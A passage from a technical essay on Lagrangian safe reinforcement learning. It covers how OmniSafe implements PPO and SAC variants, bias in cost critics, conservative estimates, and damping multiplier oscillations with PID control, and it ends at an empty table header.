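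Normalisation does not by itself change the constrained optimum. The dual update still compares the raw episode cost with the raw limit, so λ keeps changing until the cost meets the limit. But in OmniSafe, λ then settles near λ*/σ_r instead of λ*. A designer has to multiply the logged value by σ_r to read it as an exchange rate between reward and cost. Multipliers from different libraries, or from different stages of one run, aren't comparable without this conversion.

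### Clipping changes it again

PPO makes several policy updates on the same data and uses clipping to limit how far they move the policy. Clipping depends on the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. When the advantage is positive, the action stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio exceeds 1 plus a small number, often 0.2. When the advantage is negative, it stops contributing once the ratio falls below 1 minus that number.

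OmniSafe applies PPO's clipping to the combined advantage. At λ = 1, driving through the hazard has a combined advantage of +0.5, so training raises its probability until the ratio of new to old probability reaches 1.2. Beyond that point, the action's reward and cost terms both stop contributing to the gradient.

FSRL clips only the reward term. For the same action, the reward term pushes the probability up until the ratio reaches 1.2, while the cost term continues to push it down. Beyond that ratio, only the cost term affects the action's probability, whatever the value of λ. The same imbalance affects stopping, whose low reward pushes its probability down until the ratio reaches 0.8, after which only the cost term remains and pushes the probability back up. *Responsive Safety* instead clips the cost term separately, which limits how far that term can push an action's probability in the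 direction that lowers cost.

These differences appear only after the first step on each batch and build up over later steps. Such details may explain part of the gap that Ji and colleagues found between two versions of PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1. Papers that report results for "PPO-Lagrangian" need to describe their normalisation and clipping to fully specify the algorithm.

### One iteration of SAC-Lagrangian

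Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an off-policy algorithm. It stores every step in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, including steps from much older policies. Reusing data means SAC needs fewer trials, which is valuable when each trial could damage a robot.

SAC's critics are Q-functions, which take a state and an action as input, whereas PPO's critics take only a state. Q_r(s,a) estimates the discounted reward that follows action a in state s, and Q_c(s,a) estimates the discounted cost. SAC also rewards the policy for its entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, with a weight α called the temperature.

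Each update starts by drawing a batch of stored steps. The reward critics learn to predict the target

r + γ [Q_r(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action that the current policy would take there. The target contains the critic's own estimate for the next state, a technique called bootstrapping. The cost critic learns in the same way from the recorded costs, without the entropy term.

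The policy, also called the actor, then takes a step to reduce the loss in OmniSafe's version:

[α log π(a|s) − Q_r(s,a) + λ Q_c(s,a)] / (1 + λ)

SAC-Lagrangian takes states from the buffer and samples actions from the current policy. The code divides the whole actor loss, including the entropy term, by 1 + λ, so the weight of entropy relative to reward stays at α however large λ becomes. PPO-Lagrangian in the same library does not keep this relative weight constant.

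After the policy step, OmniSafe can adjust α automatically. The target entropy is minus the number of action dimensions, which is −2 for a robot with two actuators. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.) OmniSafe raises α when the policy's entropy is below this target and lowers it when the entropy is above. The code then updates λ from the average cost of recent episodes, but only after a warm-up period.

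### Old data and learned slopes

In PPO, the critics help to assign each sampled action a number, and the gradient comes from the policy's own probabilities. SAC sends the gradient through the critics themselves. It writes the action as a function of θ, the state and some random noise, and asks how a small change of the action would change Q_r and Q_c. The resulting direction is

E[ (∇_a Q_r − λ ∇_a Q_c) · ∂a/∂θ ]

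plus a term for entropy. The slopes of the critics matter here more than their values, and a critic can be accurate in value but badly wrong in slope. Suppose the cost critic's error for a steering angle a is 0.1 × sin(20a). The error never exceeds 0.1, but its slope reaches 2, which could easily reverse the direction that the critic recommends.

The states also differ, because the batch is drawn from the mixture of policies that filled the buffer. The averages in g_r and g_c therefore cover states that the current policy may no longer visit. If early policies drove straight through hazards, the buffer will contain many states inside hazards long after the robot has learned to avoid them. An angle computed from this batch measures the conflict over the replayed states, so a designer needs fresh episodes to measure it for the current policy.

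The entropy term in SAC-Lagrangian adds a third gradient. At a solution of the entropy-regularised problem, the policy's reward gradient plus α times its entropy gradient equals λ g_c. The reward and cost gradients therefore don't have to be parallel at the end of a run, even if the constraint binds and training has reached a solution. The deviation is slight when α is small, but the log should include α so that readers can judge how much entropy might affect the cosine between the two gradients.

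The two adaptive coefficients can also work against each other. In a narrow gap between two hazards, random steering raises cost, so a large λ pushes the policy to steer precisely, which lowers its entropy. If the entropy falls below the target, α rises and makes steering more random again, which raises cost and then λ. As both coefficients grow, reward loses influence without any change in the angle between the reward and cost gradients.

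### Critics that cannot keep up with λ

Earlier Lagrangian methods often trained a single critic on the combined signal r − λc. *Responsive Safety* uses separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change rapidly. Suppose the discounted reward from a state is 10 and the discounted cost is 4. If λ rises from 1 to 2, the combined value falls from 6 to 2, but a single critic would still output 6 just after the change. With separate critics, the algorithm can compute the new value immediately.

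Separate critics still lag behind λ indirectly, because a higher λ changes the policy, and both critics then have to learn the consequences of the different states it visits and actions it chooses. SAC deliberately slows this process by computing its training targets with delayed copies of the critics, called target networks, which move only a small fraction of the way towards the current critics at each update. With a fraction of 0.005, a target network needs about 140 updates to close half of a gap.

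In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite lag, in which the multiplier trails rapid changes in the policy's safety. Their algorithm, SAC-ALaM, uses a network to give each state its own multiplier and adds a penalty that responds immediately to a violation. An ordinary SAC-Lagrangian run has both lags, so λ may respond to a policy that has already changed while the actor relies on cost estimates for an earlier policy.

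### Why the cost critic underestimates

Off-policy training tends to produce cost estimates that are too low. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the way training favors actions with low estimated cost whenever λ is positive. The selected actions tend to be ones whose costs are underestimated, so their estimates are too low on average even if the errors average to zero over all actions.

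Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 12 only when both are too high, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average is 9. If a policy picks the action with the lower estimate, the critic will therefore underestimate the policy's cost on average.

Bootstrapping then spreads the error, because the low estimate for one state becomes part of the target for the states before it. If every target is too low by 0.1, the errors can add up to 10 at a discount factor of 0.99. Old data make the error worse, because the critic has to estimate the value of actions that the buffer may hardly contain.

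Conflict between reward and cost probably makes the bias worse. The actor loss favours actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost. Near a hazard, most actions with high true reward are also costly, so if an action appears to have high reward and low cost, the critic has likely underestimated its cost. The angle between the reward and cost gradients computed from such a critic can also be wider than the true angle.

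To test for the bias, Wu and colleagues trained SAC-Lagrangian on two tasks. During training, they repeatedly ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policies satisfied the constraint poorly. These two problems occurred together, but Wu and colleagues found stronger evidence that the underestimation contributes to poor constraint satisfaction when they raised the cost estimates.

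A policy that maximises a noisy reward estimate tends to pick actions whose reward the critic overestimates, so SAC trains two reward critics and uses the lower estimate. Because the corresponding error for cost is underestimation, the equivalent precaution would be to use the higher of two cost estimates. OmniSafe's SAC-Lagrangian loss uses the lower of two reward estimates but has only one cost critic.

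### When the biased estimate also sets λ

Errors in the cost critic matter more than errors in the reward critic because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the dual update compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit. A reward critic can be far off and still improve the policy if it ranks actions correctly. Suppose the cost limit is 25. If the true cost is 24 but the estimate is 26, λ rises when it should fall. If the true cost is 26 but the estimate is 24, λ falls while the policy is unsafe.

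The harm this does depends on where the dual update gets its cost. If the critic's estimates are uniformly 20 per cent too low and the update uses them, λ stops rising when the estimated cost reaches the limit of 25, even though the true cost is 31.25. The policy then settles a quarter over the limit, while both λ and the estimated cost look normal in the log.

If λ is updated from the measured cost of recent episodes, as in OmniSafe, the same bias does little lasting damage. Shrinking every cost estimate by 20 per cent shrinks the critic's slopes by the same proportion, and a 25 per cent larger λ compensates. But adjusting λ can't correct errors that differ between actions. If the critic wrongly assigns a low cost to one path between two hazards, a larger λ pushes the robot more strongly toward that path.

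A critic-based update also needs a cost estimate that is comparable to the limit d. The critic estimates discounted cost, usually from states throughout the replay buffer, while a designer typically limits the undiscounted cost of a full episode. The designer should check which cost the implementation uses before choosing d, and should in any case measure the final policy's cost in fresh episodes.

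### Conservative cost estimates

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), which trains several cost critics that differ only in their initial weights. It estimates the cost as the critics' mean plus k times their standard deviation. If three critics estimate 20, 24 and 28, the mean is 24 and the standard deviation is about 3.3, so with k = 0.5 the conservative estimate is 25.6. If the cost limit is 25, this estimate raises λ, whereas the mean alone would lower it.

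The estimate is most conservative where the critics' predictions differ most, usually where data are scarce. This makes policies safer but can rule out feasible policies that earn more reward. CAL therefore adds an augmented Lagrangian term, an extra penalty on the current violation that stabilizes the policy near the limit. More data then accumulate there, the critics' predictions converge, and the safety margin shrinks.

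Wu and colleagues removed each part in turn. Setting k = 0 significantly increased violations, and on two tasks, PointButton2 and CarButton1, training never found a policy that met the limit. Setting k too high reduced reward. Without the augmented term, performance oscillated severely, with lower reward and more violations. A conservative critic therefore addresses persistent violations that no choice of λ is guaranteed to remove, but the oscillation needs a separate remedy.

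On Safety Gym and simulated robots with speed limits, CAL matched leading on-policy methods on reward and constraint satisfaction with far fewer samples. When data were limited, it also beat three off-policy methods, including SAC with a PID update, so a better dual update was not enough to make up for the other differences.

Disagreement between critics is an imperfect measure of their error. Early in training on PointButton2, the cost estimate that was meant to be conservative did not exceed the true cost. Wu and colleagues attribute this to sparse costs, which make the values hard to learn. If the robot has rarely touched a hazard so far, all the critics can predict a low cost and be wrong.

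The same work includes a commercial test in which an algorithm bid for advertising slots on behalf of 47,244 advertisers. The goal was to maximise their total payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment. The policy could change only once a week, so it had to learn from large batches of old data. In the fourth week, CAL brought in 226 units of payment, against 58 for SAC with a PID update. CAL still violated 17.3 per cent of the targets, compared with 23.1 per cent for SAC.

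In 2026, Li and colleagues still attributed the poor safety of off-policy Lagrangian and PID-Lagrangian methods to underestimated cost. They report that CAL achieves strong safety and uses data efficiently, but needs many training updates per step of experience. They see a need for a principled way to combine conservative cost estimates with exploration that respects the limit. Their method provides one, partly by resolving conflicts between reward and cost when it chooses exploratory actions.

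### What the two algorithms do about conflict

PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian handle gradient conflict only by setting the relative weight of reward and cost. Neither computes p, the inner product of g_r and g_c. Two PPO-Lagrangian runs with the same cost history and dual update will have the same λ, even if the angle between the gradients is 27 degrees in one run and 63 degrees in the other.

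Both algorithms subtract a cost term from a reward term, and opposing contributions to the gradient cancel as a by-product. In PPO-Lagrangian, opposing terms cancel within each action's advantage and again in the average over actions. In SAC-Lagrangian, they cancel where the reward and cost critics slope in the same direction. The optimiser receives only the combined gradient. If that gradient is small, the policy may have nearly converged, the two objectives may conflict, or both gradients may be small, and neither algorithm distinguishes among these cases.

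### Meta SAC-Lag

*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati et al., 2024), a variant of SAC-Lagrangian, does use the inner product of the gradients, but only indirectly. It adjusts the cost limit and the temperature with metagradients to avoid tuning them by hand. This involves differentiating through a training update to calculate how each hyperparameter affected the resulting policy.

The algorithm first updates λ using the cost critic on replayed data, then updates the policy with the new λ. On a new sample of states, it computes how a slightly different limit would have changed λ, and therefore the policy, and therefore λQ_c − Q_r. It then moves the limit in the direction that increases λQ_c − Q_r. Honari and colleagues say they chose this direction so that the limit reflects the policy's worst-case performance. A similar step adjusts α to improve the balance of reward and cost from the starting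 states.

The results on five simulated tasks were mixed. The table compares the algorithm with SAC-Lagrangian at a fixed, manually tuned limit. The violation rate is the share of episodes that ended in a failure.

| Task | Return, fixed limit | Violation rate, fixed limit | Return, Meta SAC-Lag | Violation rate, Meta SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid at limited speed | 956 | 0.42 | 813 | 0.49 |
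| Closing a drawer | 2.2 | 0.69 | 63.1 | 0.20 |
| Driving in a circle | 11.7 | 0.10 | 13.8 | 0.31 |
| Pushing a box without toppling it | −6.6 | 0.66 | 7.5 | 0.004 |
| Turning an egg | 129 | 0.21 | 115 | 0.11 |

Meta SAC-Lag lowered the violation rate on three tasks and raised it on two. It did better on both measures for the drawer and the box, and worse on both for the humanoid. It still relied on some tuning, because Honari and colleagues started λ at values between 10 and 1,000 that they had tuned for the fixed-limit version.

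The effect of the metagradient on the limit follows from the two updates it passes through. Let β_λ and β_θ be the step sizes for the multiplier and the policy, and assume small, plain gradient steps in place of the RMSProp optimiser that Honari and colleagues used. Raising the limit by δ lowers the new λ by β_λ δ. This shifts the new policy parameters by β_θ β_λ δ g_c, because the update subtracts less of the cost gradient. To first order, λJ_C − J_R then changes by

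β_θ β_λ δ (λ|g_c|² − p)

The limit therefore rises when λ is above p/|g_c|² and falls when λ is below it. At that value, the lower end of the window, a Lagrangian step leaves cost unchanged. When the gradients do not conflict, p is zero or negative, so the limit rises for any positive λ. The algorithm responds to conflict by changing how much cost it allows, but the policy update still follows g_r − λ g_c plus the entropy term.

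This response can't determine how much cost is acceptable. At a constrained optimum, p equals λ|g_c|² for any limit, so the metagradient is zero there if the entropy term is negligible. The learned limit can therefore converge to many different values, depending on the path of training. A policy that meets the learned limit may still exceed the original limit the designer needs, so the designer has to test the policy against the original.

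## Why the cost and the multiplier oscillate during training

In many Lagrangian runs, the cost and λ are still oscillating when training stops. Early on, a policy optimized for reward exceeds the cost limit, so each dual update raises λ. The policy updates then give more weight to cost, and the cost begins to fall. But λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost reaches the limit. The policy updates give cost the most weight at that point, so the cost drops well below the limit.

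From there λ declines, but the cost keeps falling until λ returns to λ*, the correct multiplier. Once λ drops below λ*, the reward gradient dominates and the cost rises again. λ reaches its lowest point as the cost passes the limit, and the cycle repeats.

In a training log, λ therefore lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. It peaks when the cost falls through the limit and reaches its minimum when the cost rises through it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* shows this pattern in DoggoButton1, a Safety Gym task with a four-legged robot. Control engineers call the plain dual update integral control because the correction is proportional to the accumulated error. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that policies usually start far from safe, and that forcing λ to close this large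 gap at once leads to sharp early spikes in cost.

### The smallest example

Suppose a policy has one parameter x, its reward is x, its cost is also x, and the cost limit is 0. If x and λ change continuously, they follow

x′ = 1 − λ

λ′ = αx

where a prime marks a rate of change and α is the speed of the multiplier relative to the policy. Both stand still only at x = 0 and λ = 1. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives x″ = −αx, the equation of a spring without friction. The cost swings around 0 and the multiplier around 1, with a period of 2π/√α. The quantity αx² + (λ − 1)² never changes, so the swings never shrink.

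If training starts at the limit with λ = 0, then λ swings between 0 and 2, and x between −1/√α and 1/√α. At α = 0.01, the cost overshoots the limit by 10 and a cycle lasts about 63 units of time. At α = 1, it overshoots by 1 and a cycle lasts about 6.3. A faster multiplier makes the swings in cost smaller and shorter. *Responsive Safety* reports the same trend in the DoggoGoal2 task, where the oscillation eventually disappeared at high dual step sizes, but the return also fell.

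A cost that oscillates evenly around the limit is above it about half the time. This may explain why 47.3 per cent of the later time steps in the run by Spoor and colleagues violated the limit, even though the cost had come down to it.

### Discrete steps and delays make the swings grow

Real training takes discrete steps. If both variables update at once from their old values, the rules are

x ← x + η_x (1 − λ)

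λ ← λ + η_λ x

If x and λ − 1 are each divided by the square root of their step size, every update multiplies the distance from the resting point by √(1 + η_x η_λ). *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains this geometrically: the continuous path is a closed curve, and a step along its tangent always ends outside it. With both step sizes at 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5 per cent per update, but a cycle takes 63 updates, so each cycle is 37 per cent larger than the last.

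Updating the variables in turn stops this growth. Bailey and colleagues prove that if the second variable's update uses the first one's new value, and the steps are not too large, the pair keeps cycling at a roughly constant distance from the equilibrium. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, also find that alternating updates stay bounded where simultaneous ones diverge, but conjecture that ordinary positive momentum makes even alternating updates diverge. Their results concern bilinear problems, in which the objective is linear in each variable when the other is fixed. For problems with some curvature, *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) includes randomly generated cases in which alternating updates with momentum converge and simultaneous ones diverge.

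OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian alternates its updates, but it averages cost over 50 episodes, so the cost estimate lags behind the policy and the swings grow again. If the estimate lags by n updates, each swing in the example is roughly exp(πn√(η_x η_λ)) times as large as the last. At two episodes per iteration, the lag is about 12 updates, so with both step sizes at 0.01 the swings grow by about 46 per cent per cycle.

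The rule that λ cannot be negative limits how large the swings grow. When a large swing brings λ to zero, λ stays there while x climbs back to the limit. λ then rises from zero, so each cycle begins at almost the same point as the last. The run settles into a repeating cycle with λ between 0 and roughly 2. Holding and Lestas (2017), in *Stability and instability in saddle point dynamics Part II*, prove a related result for a broad class of problems: even with restrictions such as λ ≥ 0, the long-run motion follows a linear equation and can be an oscillation.

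### Where damping comes from

Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, derived the general version of the spring equation, which *Responsive Safety* restates with an adjustable multiplier speed α. For a policy with parameters θ and a positive λ, it becomes

θ″ + Aθ′ + α (J_C − d) g_c = 0

A = λ∇²J_C − ∇²J_R

where ∇² denotes the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature. The last term on the left of the first equation acts as a spring that pulls the cost back to the limit, and Aθ′ acts as friction. The total energy is

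½|θ′|² + ½α (J_C − d)²

and it changes at the rate −θ′ · Aθ′. If A is positive definite, meaning that v · Av is positive for every non-zero direction v, any movement loses energy. As long as the parameters stay bounded, the policy then comes to rest on the limit. If A is zero, the oscillation continues undiminished, and if v · Av is negative along the direction of movement, the swings grow.

Friction is positive when additional movement brings less and less reward or more and more cost. In the small example, changing the reward from x to x − cx²/2 turns the spring equation into

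x″ + cx′ + αx = 0

The oscillation disappears once c is at least 2√α. With c = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the oscillation shrinks to 3 per cent of its size over each cycle. With the same c and α = 1, it shrinks only to 73 per cent, because each cycle is too short for damping to have much effect.

In discrete training, the swings shrink only if this friction also outweighs the growth caused by delay. With small simultaneous steps, that requires η_λ to be below c. If updates alternate but the cost estimate lags by n updates, η_λ has to be below roughly c/n, so the largest dual step size that still damps the swings is about a twelfth as large at a lag of 12 updates as at a lag of one.

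Platt and Barr's two test problems illustrate how curvature affects the oscillations. In the first, they looked for a short tour through a set of cities by minimising a quadratic function, and the method converged. In the second, they recovered a code from a noisy signal by minimising a linear function, and the oscillations did not die down until they added a quadratic penalty on the constraint violation. Adding proportional and derivative terms to the dual update also changes the damping.

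### Why a CMDP supplies so little

Expected reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so when a CMDP is written in terms of that measure, A is zero and nothing in the problem itself damps oscillation. Holding and Lestas (2017), in *Stability and instability in saddle point dynamics*, show that with linear constraints, oscillation can persist only in directions where the objective is linear. They also prove that when such oscillations exist, arbitrarily small random disturbances can make the variance grow without bound. Policy gradients estimated from samples contain such disturbances at every update.

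In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height under a limit. Within a single run, the policy swung between walking normally and lying on the ground.

However, training changes θ, and reward and cost are usually curved functions of θ. This curvature does not necessarily damp the oscillation. Suppose the robot takes the route through a hazard with probability q, where q is a smooth S-shaped function of one parameter, and that reward and cost both equal q. A is then positive during parts of the cycle and negative during others, and the gains and losses of energy cancel exactly. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves that a wider class of such problems, which are bilinear in smooth functions of the parameters, can cycle without damping. A neural network's curvature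 is more complicated and could either damp the oscillation or amplify it.

An entropy bonus adds curvature more dependably. With weight τ, it adds τ/(q(1 − q)) to the friction if training adjusts q directly. This is 4τ when both routes are equally likely and more otherwise. However, the bonus also makes the policy act more randomly than the constrained problem requires.

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, combine an entropy term with a quadratic term that pulls λ towards zero, and prove that the policy itself converges. In the small example, a quadratic term like this changes the multiplier's equation to λ′ = αx − κλ, which adds friction of strength κ. But the system then settles at x = κ/α, slightly over the limit, so the designer must set a stricter limit to compensate.

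### How conflict and oscillation are related

The angle between g_r and g_c doesn't indicate whether training will settle. The two gradients are parallel at an optimum with a binding constraint, so they conflict strongly near the solution whether a run oscillates or converges. In the small example, the cosine between them is 1 throughout the cycle. Adding some curvature to the reward makes the oscillation die out, but the cosine is still 1 near the limit.

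Gradient conflict drives one part of the cycle, because when λ is low, a step that raises reward also pushes the cost back over the limit. The cycle continues because λ responds to accumulated violations and because reward and cost have too little curvature to damp the overshoot.

### The assumption that λ moves slowly

Many convergence proofs assume that the policy learns much faster than λ changes. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) requires the step sizes for the policy, η_θ, and the multiplier, η_λ, to shrink over time, and the ratio η_λ/η_θ to approach zero. If η_θ is k^(−0.6) and η_λ is k^(−0.9) at update k, the ratio is 0.13 after a thousand updates and 0.016 after a million. In the paper's actor-critic version, the critic learns faster than the policy. The paper proves convergence to a feasible policy if, among other conditions, every local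 minimum of the cost is feasible.

Updating λ slowly helps when the policy can finish adapting to one value of λ before λ changes much. In the example with curvature, x settles near (1 − λ)/c, and λ then moves to 1 without overshooting. Without curvature, x keeps rising while λ is below 1 and falling while λ is above 1, so slowing λ down only makes the swings longer and larger.

*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) shows that a sufficiently large finite ratio between the two learning rates is enough for convergence near a solution with suitable curvature, but the result doesn't rule out cycles elsewhere.

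The assumption is also a poor guide to training runs of ordinary length. Implementations often keep both step sizes constant, so their ratio never approaches zero. Ding and colleagues point out that a proof about the limit of infinite training allows arbitrarily slow progress and any amount of overshoot along the way. If the multiplier changes slowly, the policy may also violate the cost limit for many iterations before the penalty takes full effect.

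### Reading the training curves

Cycles are easiest to see in individual runs because averaging can hide them. If one run has a cost of 48 while another has a cost of 2, their average is 25. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the walker's training looked stable when averaged over several seeds, even though single runs swung dramatically.

Averaging over time also hides cycles. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound that, for the plain dual update, limits the average excess cost over K updates to at most (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK). If η is 0.01 and λ rises from 0 to 5 over 1,000 updates, the average cost is at most 0.5 over the limit. With a limit of 25, a run that alternates between costs of 48 and 3 would satisfy this bound.

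The table lists the usual causes of an unsteady cost curve and a test for each.

| Cause | Pattern in a single run | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback cycle | Cost and λ swing with a steady period, and λ peaks as the cost falls through the limit | Hold λ at its average over one cycle. The regular swings should stop. |
| Sampling noise | Cost jumps irregularly from one update to the next | Run the policies from a high point and a low point for 100 fresh episodes each. Their costs should be similar. |
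| Critic lag | The predicted cost trails the measured cost, and the cost keeps rising after λ has passed the middle of its range | Train the critics more between policy updates. The swings should shrink. |
| λ learning rate too high | λ jumps between very low and very high values within a few updates, and the return is poor | Cut the rate tenfold. λ should become steadier and the return should recover. |

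λ is a running total of past excess cost, so it lags behind any regular fluctuation in the cost by a quarter of a cycle, even one that λ did not cause. The quarter-cycle lag therefore does not prove that there is a feedback cycle, which is why the table includes a check with λ held fixed. Another check is to divide η_λ by four, which should roughly double the period of a feedback cycle if λ follows the plain dual update. Adam would obscure this change because it rescales the steps.

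Noise can look like oscillation when each cost estimate averages only a few episodes. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, the average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 9, so logged costs of 20 and 35 could easily come from the same policy. With 100 episodes, the standard error falls to 4.

Critic lag and a feedback cycle often occur together, because the lag adds to the delay that makes the swings grow. The timing of the peaks in cost and λ helps to tell them apart. Without extra delay, the cost peaks as λ passes the middle of its range. If the cost peaks much later, the policy is responding slowly to λ, possibly because of the critics or the optimiser's momentum. If λ peaks well after the cost in fresh episodes has fallen below the limit, the dual update is using a delayed cost estimate.

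A λ learning rate that is too high is easy to miss because the cost curve can look good. *Responsive Safety* compares λ learning rates of 0.001 and 0.1 in DoggoButton1. The higher rate removed the oscillation in cost, but the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), swung between its extremes and the return was lower.

A run can also be too short to show the oscillation. With both step sizes at 0.01, a cycle in the small example takes about 630 updates. A run of 300 updates could end as the cost falls through the limit and appear to have converged, even though λ would be near its peak and the cost still falling. If λ only climbs while the cost stays high, the run has a different problem from oscillation. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* gives an example in which the cost critic fails to recognise an unsafe action, so λ grows without bound and the policy never becomes safer.

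## Choosing and tuning the rule that updates the multiplier

Every rule for updating the multiplier sets the weight on the cost gradient. A good rule can reduce the swings in cost and bring a policy to its cost limit sooner, but it can't change the angle between g_r and g_c at a given policy or widen the range of multipliers that improve both reward and cost.

The rules are easy to compare on the one-variable oscillator, where x, the excess of cost over the limit, changes at the rate 1 − λ and the correct multiplier is 1.

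| Rule | Weight on cost | Damping | Where the cost settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | A constant λ | No cycle to damp | Nowhere, unless λ is exactly 1 |
| Gradient ascent | λ, with λ′ = αx | 0 | It keeps swinging around the limit |
| Proportional-integral (PI) | K_P x + α∫x | K_P | At the limit |
| Augmented Lagrangian | λ + ρx, with λ′ = αx | ρ | At the limit |
| Quadratic regularisation | βx | No cycle to damp | 1/β over the limit |
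| Log barrier | 1/(−τx), at most τ | No cycle to damp | 1/τ under the limit, if τ is above 1 |

### Fixed weights and gradient ascent

Fixing λ removes the feedback that can make the cost and multiplier oscillate, but λ then can't adjust to meet the limit. With a curvature of 0.1 in the reward, the cost in the example settles at (1 − λ)/0.1, so setting λ 10 per cent too low leaves the cost one unit over the limit.

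The best constant λ that Spoor and colleagues found rose with task difficulty from Circle1 through Goal1 to Button1, then fell on Push1, the hardest of the four. Return and cost traded off along an almost straight line, so nearly the same λ is optimal for policies with very different costs. This may be why a small change in λ changed the cost so much.

Gradient ascent, the plain dual update, beat the best constant λ on Button1 and Push1. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to λ starting near zero, which lets the policy learn to earn reward before it brings its cost down, whereas a constant λ restricts the policy from the start. On Push1, training had not fully converged after ten million steps, so the advantage there may partly reflect faster learning.

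Gradient ascent has one main setting, the step size η, which must be large enough for λ to reach the correct value early in the run. If the cost stays 23 over the limit and λ has to reach 4.6 within 100 updates, η must be at least 0.002. But η also determines the period and height of the swings, and no value of it adds damping.

### Adding a proportional term

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* separates these two purposes. Its rule keeps a running total I of past excess and adds two further terms:

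I ← max(0, I + J_C − d)

λ ← max(0, K_P (J_C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − J_C,previous))

The proportional term K_P responds to the current excess, the integral term K_I to the accumulated excess, and the derivative term K_D to a rise in cost. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule reduces to gradient ascent with η = K_I.

In the oscillator, a proportional term changes the multiplier's equation to λ′ = αx + K_P x′. Since x″ = −λ′, the cost follows

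x″ + K_P x′ + αx = 0

K_P therefore acts as friction. The swings disappear once K_P reaches 2√α, the point of critical damping. In the table, the system starts at the limit with λ = 0 and α = 0.01, so the critical value is 0.2.

| K_P | First peak over the limit | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Swings never shrink |
| 0.02 | 8.6 | Each swing is 53% of the last |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | Each swing is 3% of the last |
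| 0.2 | 3.7 | No swings |
| 1 | 0.96 | No swings, but the excess halves only every 69 units of time |

Too much proportional control slows the return to the limit. At K_P = 1 the first peak is small, but the cost's excess over the limit then takes longer to halve than one full undamped cycle. The integral term is still necessary because, without it, λ can equal 1 only if x stays at 1/K_P, which would keep the policy permanently over the limit.

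The critical value depends on how fast the policy moves, which a designer seldom knows. The period of the swings supplies that information. If a run with K_P = 0 swings with a period of T updates, the oscillator equation gives critical damping at

K_P = K_I T/π

A run with K_I = 0.002 and a period of 200 updates would need a K_P of about 0.13. This is only a starting point, because the formula ignores delays and any damping the problem itself provides.

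In a network with many parameters, the proportional term adds K_P g_c g_cᵀ to the friction matrix A. This added friction resists only movement that changes the cost, so K_P has no effect when a policy alternates between two routes with equal cost.

In the oscillator, the derivative term slows a rise in cost by a factor of 1 + K_D but does not affect a fall. With α = 0.01 and no proportional term, K_D = 3 lowers the first peak from 10 to 5, but later swings stay at 5 instead of dying out.

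Both added terms also pass noise directly into λ. If the cost estimate has a standard error of 9, as with 20 episodes in the earlier example, K_P = 1 makes λ jump by about 9 from one update to the next. *Responsive Safety* smooths the proportional input with a moving average that keeps 95 per cent of its old value at each update. This would cut the jumps to about 1.4, but it delays the response by an average of 19 updates. Collecting more episodes per update reduces the noise without that delay, but uses more data.

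### How well proportional control worked in Safety Gym

The 2020 experiments in *Responsive Safety* cover four Safety Gym tasks: PointGoal1, CarButton1, DoggoGoal2 and DoggoButton1. They varied K_I over several orders of magnitude and combined each value with a K_P of 0, 0.25 or 1, with four runs per setting.

On DoggoGoal2, with a cost limit of 50, proportional control reduced most of the oscillation to the level of the noise once K_I was above 0.0001. Returns stayed fairly high while K_I was below 0.1. PI control also reached combinations of high return and low total excess cost, summed over all of training, that gradient ascent did not reach at any step size. On all four tasks, PI control lowered this total for K_I below 0.1, so the exact value of K_I mattered less.

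When K_I was above 0.1, the integral term dominated regardless of K_P. This reduces return because λ swings between extremes, as it did in the DoggoButton1 runs with a high λ learning rate. With PI control at K_I = 0.001 in the same task, the weights on reward and cost stayed fairly steady, so the policy could learn from reward at every update.

Derivative control removed the initial overshoot in DoggoButton1, with or without a proportional term. In a PointGoal1 test where the cost limit rose from 10 to 35 after five million steps, the derivative term made the cost climb to the new limit more gradually.

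### A comparison with very small gains

Five years later, Spoor and colleagues tested PI control on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks and got mixed results. They set both K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and used six seeds and a cost limit of 25. They ran this comparison for more than 20 million steps, longer than the search over fixed weights, to give oscillations time to appear. The table shows the share of time steps over the limit after the cost first reached it, and the best return at a cost within the limit.

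| Task | Time over limit, gradient ascent | Time over limit, PI | Best return, gradient ascent | Best return, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
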